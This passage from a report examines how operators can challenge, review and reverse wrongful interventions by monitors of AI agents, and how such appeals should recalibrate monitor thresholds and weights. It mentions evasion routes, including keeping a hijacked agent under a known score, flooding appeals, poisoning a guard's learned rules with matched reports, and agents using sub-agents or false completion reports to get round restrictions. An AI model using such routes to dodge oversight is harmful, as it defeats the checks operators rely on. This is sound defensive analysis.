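These disputes give the exchanges information about missed errors that most companies monitoring agents lack. If the bands let through a trade at a mistaken price, which is a false negative, the trader who lost money has a strong reason to report it. When the exchanges argued for narrower opening bands, they could therefore show where the old ones had been too loose as well as where halts had been unnecessary. An operator has no such reason to report that a monitor missed misbehaviour by the operator's own agent.

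### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Moise could study thousands of halts without asking any trader for private records, because the price after each halt was public. The records of the shop's update agent are private, and even with them nobody could observe what the agent would have done if the monitor had let it continue.

A halt also applies to everyone who wants to trade the stock and implies no wrongdoing by any of them. The same faulty rules hurt small investors and large ones such as BlackRock and Vanguard, and the large ones had the money and expertise to press for changes. An intervention against an agent mostly affects one operator, who may not know that hundreds of others have the same complaint.

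The exchanges must also report on how the system performed in a major market event if the SEC asks, and supply certain unpublished data within 30 days. No regulator has a comparable arrangement with Anthropic or OpenAI for wrongly blocked agents, so outside researchers mostly have to rely on the figures those companies choose to publish.

Publishing thresholds is also less risky for an exchange than for a company that monitors AI agents. The exchanges expected traders to learn the narrower opening limits and keep their offers within them, which would avoid some halts. If a company published the exact score at which its monitor cuts off an agent, honest operators could adjust in the same way, but an attacker could keep a hijacked agent just below that score.

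## What a working challenge process needs

A broker who disputes a stock trade knows the rule, the deadline and who will decide, but the operator of a stopped agent rarely knows all three. The table compares the main cases and omits legal procedures that apply only in some countries.

| Case | Who may challenge | Reason given | Who reviews | Meanwhile | What success restores | Does the system learn? |
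|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code block | The user | A rule's name or a fixed phrase | Nobody; the user permits a retry | The agent looks for another route | One action | Only if the user adds a rule or Anthropic changes the defaults |
| Codex denial | The user | A written rationale | The same reviewer | The agent takes a safer route or stops | One retry of one action | Only if someone changes the limits or the policy |
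| Entra block | An administrator | Type of detection and risk level | An administrator | The agent stays blocked | The agent's whole identity | "Confirm safe" should prevent similar flags; Microsoft does not explain how |
| Claude account suspension | The account holder | In Belo's case, an unnamed violation | Anthropic | The account stays suspended | The whole account | Not public |
| Switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model | The user, through a feedback command | At launch, a notice in one version only | No promised review; an identity check restores access | The weaker model does the work | The account's access to the model | Not public |
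| Disputed stock trade | Exchange members | Published price guidelines | The exchange | Other trading continues | One trade | Yes, through public rule changes |

A strength in one column does not make up for a gap in another. Codex gives the most useful reason for a refusal but sends the user back to the same reviewer that refused her. In Entra, a person can overturn the block, but Microsoft documents no way for the agent's sponsor to request that.

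Moreira and colleagues propose a contestability score from 0 to 1 that adds up weighted marks for eight properties. In their example, a hospital's X-ray system scores 0.551 even though patients have no formal way to appeal. Because the marks are added together, good explanations can make up for a missing appeal process in the score. But even an excellent explanation won't get a stopped agent running again if the operator has nobody to send it to.

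### Notice: an identifier and a usable reason

The online shop's operator learned of the 2 a.m. intervention by reading a log at 8. The monitor should have immediately sent a notice with the intervention's ID number, the action it stopped, and a reason the operator could check.

The number matters because several people may need to discuss the same event. Shi and DiFranzo recommend one especially for people who did not deploy the agent. A customer whose order failed could quote it without access to the shop's logs. It also helps people who complain late. In *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals* (2026), a user of Google's coding tools could no longer say which day Google first suspended the account.

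*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) bears on what makes a reason usable. It reports interviews with 21 people who rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter in which the city accused them of illegal holiday letting and said it used AI to find such cases. The researchers based the scenario on a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. They also showed participants how much each factor had supposedly added to the risk, such as 3.87 for the street code and 2.5 for an anonymous report.

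Every participant wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of numbers did not explain this. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. For the shop, "unfamiliar address: 15 points" would be a poor reason. A better reason would be that the agent connected from an address missing from the shop's list of data centres, which dates from 1 May, because the operator could then see the mistake immediately.

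The interviews were about an imaginary accusation against private individuals, so they are only a rough guide to what companies need. Participants who had worked on fairness in AI did want to question the weights and how the city had built the system. A security engineer at the shop might want to as well, so a notice could begin with the reason in plain language and offer the calculation on request, where disclosing it is safe.

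The main difficulty is deciding how much to disclose, since a precise reason for a block can help an attacker. But a blocked attacker already knows that the attempt failed, and can learn more by changing it slightly and trying again. Limiting repeated attempts therefore protects a monitor better than giving vague reasons does. Only details that would save an attacker many attempts are worth withholding, such as the exact score, the threshold or the phrase that triggered the monitor.

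Anthropic now names the matched rule in some of Claude Code's notices, for example "Data Exfiltration", and lets users print the rule's full wording. Belo's suspension notice named no rule. Some difference makes sense, because Claude Code's rules mainly protect users from their own agent's mistakes, while account suspensions protect other people from the user. But a suspension notice could still give the kind of violation, the time and the accounts involved.

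A notice should also distinguish a decision from a technical failure. Anthropic words the notice differently depending on whether Claude Code's classifier classifies a command as unsafe or fails to return a usable answer. In the second case, the user has to fix a fault and doesn't need to defend the command.

Finally, the notice has to reach someone who can act on it. At the agricultural technology company that lost its Claude accounts, the administrators were locked out while the company's API account kept working. A provider should send the notice to a contact address that the suspension does not affect.

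### Deadlines for operators and reviewers

Several users describe long waits for an answer. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity was told to expect reactivation within 24 to 72 hours but was still suspended after more than 90. The appeals described in *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals* had no answer by 20 April. Tom's Hardware reported that when Belo lost its accounts, many other users claimed to have been filling in Anthropic's form for months. These complaints give only the users' side and do not show how long a typical appeal takes.

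Moreira and colleagues include defined timelines in their score, but only as one of ten yes-or-no items that together make up 7% of the total. A system with no deadline would lose 0.007 points out of 1. Deadlines should count for far more when an agent has been stopped, because a correct decision is of very little use to the operator once the job has lost its purpose.

The reviewer's deadline should depend on how much harm the intervention is doing. The shop is running two versions of its software and losing orders, so it needs an answer within about an hour. If the monitor had only slowed the agent down, a few days might be acceptable. The operator's deadline for complaining should be much longer. A stock exchange can give its members 30 minutes to complain because they are watching the market, but the shop's operator was asleep for six hours. Operators may take even longer to notice errors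 in monthly or quarterly jobs.

Evidence has to be kept for at least as long as the right to complain lasts. Microsoft keeps Entra's agent detections for up to 90 days, so a six-month right to complain would outlast the evidence unless the company using Entra exported it.

A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it, or it isn't binding. The case could go to a more senior person, and the agent could regain limited access. Restoring full access automatically would be dangerous, because an attacker could file hundreds of challenges, overwhelm the reviewers and wait for the deadline to pass.

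### What the agent may do during the review

During the review, it is better to keep blocking irreversible actions and allow reversible ones under limits. Fully blocking or fully releasing the agent would prejudge whether the monitor was right.

Suppose that there is a 9% chance that the intervention was right, as with the hypothetical monitor at the start of the report. Blocking any one kind of work until morning costs the shop $500 if the agent is harmless. A hijacked agent could do $300 of damage by rewriting product descriptions, which the shop can restore from a backup, or $50,000 by deleting customer records that have no backup. The expected losses are:

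| Kind of work | If released | If blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting descriptions | 0.09 × $300 = $27 | 0.91 × $500 = $455 |
| Deleting records | 0.09 × $50,000 = $4,500 | 0.91 × $500 = $455 |

The shop should let the agent work on the descriptions and keep it away from the records. The chance that the agent is dangerous is the same in both rows, and only the damage that would remain afterwards differs.

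In MI9, the framework from Barclays, Wang and colleagues describe four levels of restriction short of a shutdown. The mildest adds monitoring and has a person approve risky decisions. The second lets the agent finish its current task but not plan a new one. The third withdraws certain tools or replaces them with read-only versions. The fourth moves the agent to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but fake results, so a reviewer can watch what it tries to do. Anyone who uses the fourth level must discard the agent's reports afterwards, because the agent may record a job as finished when nothing happened.

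The effects of read-only access can't always be reversed. If the shop's agent had been hijacked, it could have copied passwords without changing a single file, and the attacker would still have them after the agent's access was removed. Small changes can also add up. The shop can easily correct one wrong price, but not 10,000 orders placed at wrong prices. A temporary release therefore needs limits on the data the agent can read, the number of changes it can make and the money it can spend.

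The release should also end automatically. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes people briefly taking control of an automated system, such as a driver who pauses automatic parking while children pass. The system returns to normal after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back. A temporary release could work the same way, with the restrictions returning unless a reviewer has lifted them.

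Sometimes the block itself does irreversible harm. The shop cannot recover every order it loses while its servers run different versions, and a half-finished series of trades can cost a bank money every minute. Letting the agent finish may be best, but if the agent has been hijacked, its current task could be the attack. It is safer for a person or a separate program to finish the work or restore its last stable state.

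### Why asking the same classifier again adds little

An independent review needs a different decision-maker, evidence that the monitor did not have and the power to overturn. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, a second reviewer examines every block, and an action goes ahead if the second reviewer clears it. Then

share of harmless actions still blocked = 5% × *c*,

where *c* is the chance that the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake. If the second reviewer also errs 5% of the time and its errors have nothing to do with the first one's, *c* is 5% and both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. If the two always err together, *c* is 100% and both are wrong in 5%. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, 25 would stay blocked with the independent reviewer and 500 with the other. If the second reviewer repeated half of the mistakes, 250 would stay blocked.

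Rerunning the same classifier on the same evidence is likely to repeat most of its mistakes. Claude Code's classifier had no access to the fact that the developer was the only author on her branch, and rerunning it would not supply that fact. Rerunning helps only when the classifier's output varies by chance between runs.

Thinking harder about the same evidence can help more. In Anthropic's March test, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier cleared about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks. Many of these were probably easy to correct, because the first stage errs towards blocking. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions. Any reviewer that can overturn blocks will sometimes let an attacker back in, however independent it is.

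Some evidence suggests that new information helps. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the code repository and its surroundings. On a new set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. This test measured missed attacks, and nobody has published the equivalent result for actions blocked by mistake.

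A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. If she reads only the monitor's summary, she has a shortened version of the monitor's evidence. Shi and DiFranzo looked for independent checking in 63 documents and did not automatically count a second call to the same model. Only four clearly described a checker that was separate from the agent or used meaningfully different evidence.

Many people in the holiday-letting interviews similarly asked for an outside mediator, whom one described as "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". At the shop, this could be an engineer from another team who can read the calendar, the password log and the current list of addresses. She must also be able to restore the agent or order others to restore it, because if she can only advise the team that set up the monitor, that team is still judging its own work.

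Other users shared Tanwe's doubt that a person had read their appeals. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote that every appeal had brought only an automated reply upholding the suspension. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a Codex user reported a rejection within ten minutes and blamed a bot. Neither report proves that no person read the appeals, but a company could largely address the suspicion by stating in each reply what evidence the reviewer examined.

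Having a fully independent reviewer for every blocked command would be too expensive. For a refused test run, review by a different model that can read the command's output is probably enough. An intervention that stops a whole business justifies review by a person from outside the monitoring team.

### What the study of human testers implies for reviewers

People can be poor at this kind of work, even though they seem the natural choice to review appeals. Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

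The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it makes the classifier and published the study in an article explaining why auto mode would become the default. The testers were also working on other people's code, so they may have cared less than a developer protecting her own project. The article also reports no comparison on harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

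A second reviewer can also add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. They should have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, but perhaps the commands it missed also looked harmless to them. Using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The article does not report how many different commands the study used, so a few hard ones could account for the pattern.

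Reviewing an appeal differs from the testers' task. The testers were busy with something else when the request appeared, and nobody had told them that it might be dangerous. An appeal reviewer opens one disputed case, knows that somebody alleges a mistake and can look for evidence. She also has to recognise that an action was harmless, while the testers had to recognise a danger. Her error rate could be far lower than theirs, but the study did not measure it.

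The decline over a session is a more relevant warning. About nine in ten appeals to Anthropic fail, so a reviewer there may expect the next one to fail. OpenAI blames careless approvals on fatigue and lack of expertise, and both could affect appeals. A tired reviewer may reject the recruiter's appeal over the CVs because the last twenty appeals were bad, and a reviewer who knows nothing about security may not recognise that the CVs belong to security specialists.

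Companies can measure how accurately reviewers judge challenges by adding old cases with known answers to the queue. If reviewers uphold 40 of 100 interventions that earlier investigations proved wrong, faster replies will not correct those errors. The reviewers may need shorter shifts, better evidence or more training.

### Reversing an intervention and its effects

Restoring access is the simplest part of a reversal. The shop's agent needs new credentials, and so does any sub-agent whose credentials depended on the old ones. The new credentials should carry the same permissions as before, because finding that one address was harmless doesn't justify giving the agent broader permissions.

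People tend to give agents too much permission when they can choose what to allow. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and that many of these rules let the agent run practically anything. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. A user who is tired of a mistaken block can easily remove protection against many real dangers along with it.

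The reviewer should also state the finding. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) treats the return of Belo's access as confirmation that the suspension was a malfunction. It may well have been, but companies can also restore access as a second chance or because a customer has fixed a problem. Unless the reviewer says the intervention was wrong, it may count against the operator next time.

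Someone then has to decide whether the agent should resume its task or start again. The shop's agent could continue with server 18 if nothing has changed since 2 a.m. But if an employee has returned some of the first seventeen servers to the old version, the agent's record of its progress is out of date, and it should check every server first. A payment agent needs even more care. If the monitor stopped it between sending a payment and recording it, restarting the task could pay the supplier twice.

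Reversing an intervention may also require undoing its effects on other agents. Wang and colleagues recommend that restrictions on an agent sometimes extend to its sub-agents, so that it cannot use them to get around the restrictions. A reversal must then lift the restrictions on the sub-agents too. If the shop's stock agent paused because it was waiting for the update, somebody must restart it. If another monitor raised the stock agent's risk score because it worked with a suspect agent, that score needs correcting.

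Some losses are permanent. The shop can complete some of the failed orders in the morning, but other customers will have bought elsewhere. A few of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed thought a city should compensate someone it wrongly accused for the time spent proving the accusation wrong. Belo received an apology. An AI company could also extend a subscription or pay an agreed amount for each hour of wrongful suspension. Without compensation, the customer bears the cost of the company's mistake, and the company has less reason to avoid another.

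A single fault may also affect many people who never complain. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the social network X corrected a fault and then restored 99% of the accounts the fault had affected. Some users had spent days or weeks on individual appeals. X's accounts belong mostly to people, but correcting all the effects of a fault together would suit agents as well. When the shop's reviewer finds that the address list was out of date, she should search for every other intervention that relied on it and reverse those caused by the error. She should also tell the operators of the affected agents, so that they stop looking for a fault in their own agents.

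Few agent systems have public documentation of any of this. Shi and DiFranzo found that only two of their 63 documents clearly described recovery. Only one clearly described contestability, and it was a general paper on designing contestable AI, not a description of an agent system. They counted recovery only if a document explained how to undo, pause, repair or compensate for an outside effect. Retrying the task did not count. An outside effect can remain even after a project's files are restored, as when the agent has already sent an email.

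Another 38 documents partially described recovery, and 28 partially described contestability. Many mentioned rollback or human review without explaining what it could undo or who would answer a complaint. One researcher did all the coding, with no second coder to check it, and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail.

### The log record

Months later, someone may need to know why the monitor stopped the shop's agent and what the shop did about it. One record should cover the case from the intervention to any change in the monitor. The last column shows how the shop might fill in the record.

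| Field | Why it is there | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Everyone can refer to the same event | No. 2041, 14 May, 02:00 |
| Action | Shows what the agent was doing, for whom, and what the monitor did | Update agent, working for the operations team, had finished 17 of 40 servers; monitor cancelled its credentials |
| Evidence seen | Shows what the monitor knew and what it lacked | Hour, password reads, source address, address list of 1 May; no calendar |
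| Score | Lets a reviewer repeat the calculation | 20 + 40 + 15 = 75; threshold 70 |
| Rule and model version | Identifies the software that made the decision | Credential rule 12, weights version 4; no AI model in the monitor |
| Reviewer | Lets others judge the reviewer's independence | Engineer outside the monitoring team; read the calendar, password log and current address list |
| Finding | Separates an error from an override | Wrong input: the address belonged to the shop's new data centre; correct score 60 |
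| Remedy | Shows whether the shop undid the effects | New credentials at 09:10; remaining servers finished by 10:00; 31 failed orders completed, 7 refunded |
| Later system change | Shows whether anyone fixed the cause | Address list updates daily from 20 May |

The "action" field needs more than the name of a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes each action by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and details, the permission it relied on, the time, and the origin of the information that prompted it. The origin is useful when a reviewer suspects hijacking, because an instruction from the operations team and one hidden in a web page can produce the same command.

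The evidence must be a copy from the time of the decision. If the record only links to the address list, a reviewer in June will find the corrected list and wonder why the monitor flagged the address as unfamiliar. The record should also include interventions that the reviewer upheld, or it will make the monitor look worse than it is. A last field that is still empty months after a finding of error shows that nobody has fixed the cause. How the shop should use these findings to adjust the monitor's weights is a separate problem.

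The monitoring team could alter the record to hide an embarrassing mistake, an operator could add a calendar entry after the event, and a hijacked agent could delete evidence of what it did. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps its reviewer's transcripts on the user's computer by default. This is convenient for the user, but the transcripts are weak evidence in a dispute with someone else because the user could have edited them.

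A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. The software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each record and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. If someone changes the score in record 2041 from 75 to 85, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The person could recalculate them all, so the shop should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor. Corrections and later findings go into new entries that refer to the old number, and the original stays as it was.

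The log can still be wrong or incomplete. A monitor with a faulty address list will record the wrong information, and a person can leave an event out before it reaches the log. Having the monitor itself number the interventions makes omissions easier to notice.

These detailed records also create a privacy risk, since they can contain customers' data or passwords that the agent read. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each person only the part they need and preserving more evidence once a dispute begins. The shop could store sensitive files separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. It could then delete a customer's data after the deadline for complaints without breaking the sequence of fingerprints.

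## How a successful challenge should change thresholds and weights

The shop's address list now updates daily, according to the last line of its record for 14 May. This was the right correction because the reviewer had found a factual error. If the shop had raised the monitor's threshold instead, the list would still be out of date, and the monitor would let more actions through from every agent.

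### Matching the correction to the error

| What was wrong | Example at the shop | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The address list left out the new data centre | Update the list |
| Missing context | The monitor could not read the maintenance calendar | Give it the calendar |
| A rule | A rule cancels all credentials when blocking one login would do | Narrow the rule |
| A weight | Reading passwords counts for 50 points, though deployment agents do it routinely | Lower the weight, perhaps only for those agents |
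| The threshold | The scores are right, but the monitor intervenes when the risk is too low | Raise the threshold |

It makes sense to work down this list and recalculate the score after each correction. With the right address, the update agent scores 60, below the threshold of 70, so this case gives no reason to change anything else. The first two corrections give the monitor better information, whereas raising the threshold lets more agents work, both harmless and harmful.

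A threshold can be badly wrong even if every measurement is right. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor that compares an agent's recent reasoning with a sample of its normal reasoning. With a threshold set by a common method, the monitor gave mild warnings to roughly 90% of the normally behaving agents in the highest-risk group. The method had not reproduced the comparison that the monitor makes in operation. When this was corrected, the false warnings stopped, and the monitor still flagged every agent whose reasoning had changed.

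One reversal is enough to correct a fact such as the data centre's address, which is the same for everyone, but it is seldom enough to change a weight or a threshold. If a monitor correctly intervenes at a 10% risk of harm, about nine in ten of the agents it stops right at that threshold will be harmless. Some reversals are therefore normal, and the shop needs to know whether there are more than it planned for.

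### Where the threshold should be

The shop can set its threshold with the same comparison of expected losses that showed when an alarm about sign-in spikes was worth keeping. Let *p* be the probability that an agent will do harm, *H* the loss if the monitor misses it and *F* the loss if the monitor stops a harmless agent. Stopping the agent is the cheaper choice if

*p* × *H* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *H*).

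If a wrong intervention costs $100 and a missed harm costs $900, the monitor should intervene when the probability of harm reaches 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. This assumes that an intervention prevents the whole loss and that stopping a harmful agent costs nothing.

The formula needs a probability, and the shop's score of 75 is only a number of points. To convert it, the shop would compare old scores with what reviewers later found. Suppose that this formula fits its past cases, where *R* is the score:

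*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*/10 − 9.2)).

A score of 70 then means a 10% chance of harm, 75 means 15% and 60 means 4%. Most companies may not have enough reviewed cases to fit such a formula well. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that give each action a probability of breaking company policy, and lists calibrating these risks as an open problem.

The losses also differ between jobs, so one threshold will rarely suit every agent. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a single guard model that runs an action, asks the user or refuses, with one adjustable setting for how readily it asks. A higher setting means more questions, and the best balance was at 0.78 for high-risk services and 0.38 for low-risk ones. A company with a design like this can correct the threshold for one service without retraining the guard or affecting the others.

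### How good appeals can justify earlier intervention

A wrong intervention costs less if someone reverses it quickly. Let *r* be the share of all wrong interventions that reviewers reverse. Then

*F* = *r* × (cost if reversed) + (1 − *r*) × (cost if not reversed).

Suppose a wrong intervention costs $10 if reversed and $100 if not, and reviewers reverse 80% of such interventions. Then *F* is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $100 = $28. With *H* still at $900, the threshold falls from 10% to 28/928, or about 3%, and from 70 points to about 57 on the shop's scale.

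A better appeal process therefore leads to more wrong interventions. The shop's update agent would now lose its credentials even with a correct address list, since its score of 60 is above the new threshold. But the monitor would catch some harmful agents that it used to miss, and most operators of harmless agents that it stops would lose $10 instead of $100.

Slow reviews remove most of this advantage. If a reversal comes so late that the mistake has already cost $90, *F* rises to $92 and the threshold goes back up to about 9%.

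Overloading the reviewers can do the same, and the lower threshold may cause that overload. The additional interventions are all against agents with a 3% to 10% chance of doing harm, so more than nine in ten of them are wrong. If the monitor makes 500 wrong interventions a day and reviewers can reverse 400, they reverse 80%. If the lower threshold increases the number of wrong interventions to 2,000, they reverse only 20%, *F* becomes $82 and the best threshold is about 8%. The shop would need more reviewers before it could justify a 3% threshold.

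Reviews also cost money, including reviews of interventions that were right. If each intervention leads on average to *v* dollars of review work, the monitor should intervene when

*p* ≥ (*F* + *v*) / (*F* + *H*).

With *v* at $20, the threshold in the example rises from 3% to about 5%. It should rise a little further if some hijacked agents win their appeals, because intervening against them then prevents less harm.

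The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. The operator pays for most wrong interventions, while a missed harm may fall on the AI company or the public. A company that counts only its own support costs, say $1 for each mistake, would intervene at a probability of about 0.1%. It could cite its appeal process to justify this, even though operators lost $10 or $100 per mistake. *F* has to include the operators' losses, and *r* has to be a rate the company has measured, because a promise to review appeals quickly doesn't by itself reduce those losses.

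### Estimating how many interventions were wrong

To measure *r*, a company needs to know how many of its interventions were wrong, including those that nobody challenged. If operators challenge 400 of 10,000 interventions and reviewers reverse 100, the overturn rate is 25%, but that rate covers only the challenged interventions. Dividing 100 by 10,000 gives 1%, which is the error rate only if every unchallenged intervention was right.

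An audit sample fills the gap. Suppose that reviewers examine a random 200 of the 9,600 unchallenged interventions and find six wrong, or 3%. The estimate for all 10,000 is then

100 + (6/200) × 9,600 = 100 + 288 = 388,

which is 3.9%. Because six errors are few, the 95% interval is wide and runs from about 200 to about 720 wrong interventions. Even so, the sample rules out 25% and makes 1% very unlikely, provided the reviewers judged their cases correctly.

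The estimate of about 388 wrong interventions also changes the threshold. Reviewers reversed 100 of them, so *r* is 26% and, with the costs above, the monitor should intervene at about 8%. If the company had considered only how well its reviewers handled the complaints they received, it might have put *r* at 80% or more and set the threshold far too low.

Without an audit, successful appeals still give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, as they did for Anthropic's account bans. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) use this minimum to check whether a platform has met its own target. In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals after appeals. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform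 missed its target, no matter which users chose to appeal. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken.

A platform can lower this minimum by rejecting good appeals, so Agarwal and colleagues say that a fall in reversals is never by itself an improvement. They suggest that platforms have a sample of granted appeals rechecked by reviewers who do not know the first result. Their paper is theoretical and does not test data from any platform.

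### Learning from one-sided feedback

Machine-learning researchers call this problem "selective labels". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, uses the term for cases in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome becomes known. Medical researchers have long called it verification bias, because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing them.

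Monitors of agents have this problem in two ways. First, when the shop's monitor stops an agent, nobody can observe what the agent would have done next. Second, a reviewer could often infer this from the logs, but usually checks them only if the operator complains.

A related branch of learning theory is called "apple tasting", presumably because you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. In the version that *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses, a program answers 0 or 1 for each item and learns the correct answer only when it answers 1. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) mentions spam filtering as a common example. Users can report spam that reaches their inbox, but they may never see a good message that the filter has hidden. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the program choose which item to judge next, though it still learns nothing from an answer of 0.

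Feedback for a monitor of agents is mostly the reverse of feedback for a spam filter. Wrong interventions lead to complaints, while a wrongly allowed action produces no feedback unless someone notices the damage. In the theory, a program can get information only by giving the answer that brings feedback, even when it predicts that this answer is wrong. A monitor that followed this approach would sometimes stop agents it had classified as harmless. The shop can learn with less disruption by having reviewers read the logs of a random sample of allowed actions.

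Once reviewers have examined both challenged and sampled cases, the shop can correct for the imbalance by weighting each case by 1 divided by its chance of review. Reviewers examined every challenged intervention, so each counts once, but they examined only one in 48 of the unchallenged ones, so each of those counts 48 times. The six errors found among the unchallenged cases therefore count as 288. Of the 600 reviewed interventions, 106 were wrong, so a program trained on them without weights would learn an error rate of 18% instead of 3.9%. Weighting can't correct for groups of cases that had no chance of review, such as interventions whose logs the shop had already deleted.

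### Updating the weights after one reversal

Logistic regression is a standard method for learning weights from cases like these. It turns a weighted sum of signals into a probability, as the shop's formula does. With the shop's weights divided by ten, the sum is

*z* = −9.2 + 2*s*₁ + 5*s*₂ + 3*s*₃,

and the probability of harm is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). The signals are the unusual hour, the password reads and the unfamiliar address.

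Suppose, unlike in the real case, that all three measurements were correct and the agent was harmless anyway. The signals were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so *z* is −1.7 and *p* is 15.4%. The reviewer reverses the intervention, which gives the case an outcome *y* of 0, while a harmful case would have an outcome of 1. The program then changes each weight according to

new weight = old weight + η × (*y* − *p*) × *s*,

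where η is a small number that limits the size of each step. With η at 0.1, the weight for the unusual hour changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.154) × 1.0, or about −0.015. The starting value of −9.2 changes in the same way, as if it belonged to a signal that is always 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −9.200 | −9.215 |
| Unusual hour | 2.000 | 1.985 |
| Password reads | 5.000 | 4.988 |
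| Unfamiliar address | 3.000 | 2.992 |
| Probability of harm in this case | 15.4% | 14.9% |

The agent would still lose its credentials, because 14.9% is above the 10% threshold. Bringing the probability below 10% would take fourteen reversals of identical cases. A single harmful case with the same signals would move the model's weights about five and a half times as far in the other direction, because its prediction would have been much further from the correct answer.

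An audited case that counts 48 times is harder to handle, because multiplying this one step by 48 would drop the probability from 15% to 2% at once. It is better to learn from all the reviewed cases together, including the interventions that reviewers upheld.

The calculation also lowers all three weights, whatever reason the reviewer found for the mistake. Suppose she had found that the calendar fully explained it. A thief who reads passwords at 3 a.m. would still get a slightly lower score because of a scheduled update. If the shop adds a fourth signal for scheduled work, with a negative weight, the monitor can score scheduled updates lower without also lowering the thief's score.

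### How many reports should change a rule

Some guards have no numerical weights to adjust. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud AI Research system that improves such a guard without retraining it. Users report the guard's mistakes, and another language model turns the reports into general rules in plain English. The guard reads relevant rules before deciding later cases.

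LiSA does not use a broad rule until enough evidence supports it. If *s* cases support a rule and *c* contradict it, the system describes the rule's likely accuracy with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion, with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *c*. It then takes a cautious estimate that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule without contradictions this estimate is

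0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

One report gives a rule 0.22, four give it just under 0.55, and five give it 0.61. The default minimum is 0.55, so a rule needs five reports, or about seven after one contradiction. A rule with a single report has been right every time, but this method keeps it out of use because one success is very little evidence.

LiSA also writes narrower rules when similar cases have had different outcomes. At the shop, reports might show that reading passwords is fine for scheduled updates but suspicious during a price check. A narrow rule for each situation would work better than one rule for all password reads.

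Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1. The unchanged guard scored 0.818 and LiSA scored 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA scored 0.917. With the same share of labels reversed, it scored 0.854 if it used broad rules without waiting for enough evidence.

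These results are encouraging, but appeals would give LiSA worse information than the test did. The simulated users reported both harmful cases the guard had allowed and harmless ones it had refused, whereas an operator would mostly report the refusals. The wrong labels in the test were also random, but an attacker could deliberately file five matching reports to meet the minimum, because LiSA counts reports and the published method does not check whether they come from different people. LiSA can require stronger evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, which would help, but the researchers did not show how well this works.

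### What an approval is worth as evidence

Companies have far more user approvals than reviewed appeals, so it is tempting to train monitors on the approvals. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a similar approach for medicine, in which software would learn from cases where clinicians override its advice. According to the paper, earlier research used overrides mainly to measure how well the software worked.

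An approval is weak evidence that an action was harmless, however. Suppose that an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that users approve 97% of harmless actions, the overall approval rate in Claude Code, and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers. After an approval, the chance of danger is

(0.10 × 0.864) / (0.10 × 0.864 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 9.0%.

The approval lowered it by one percentage point. A refusal would raise it to about 34%, so refusals are rarer but much more informative. Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were, in which case their approvals would be stronger evidence.

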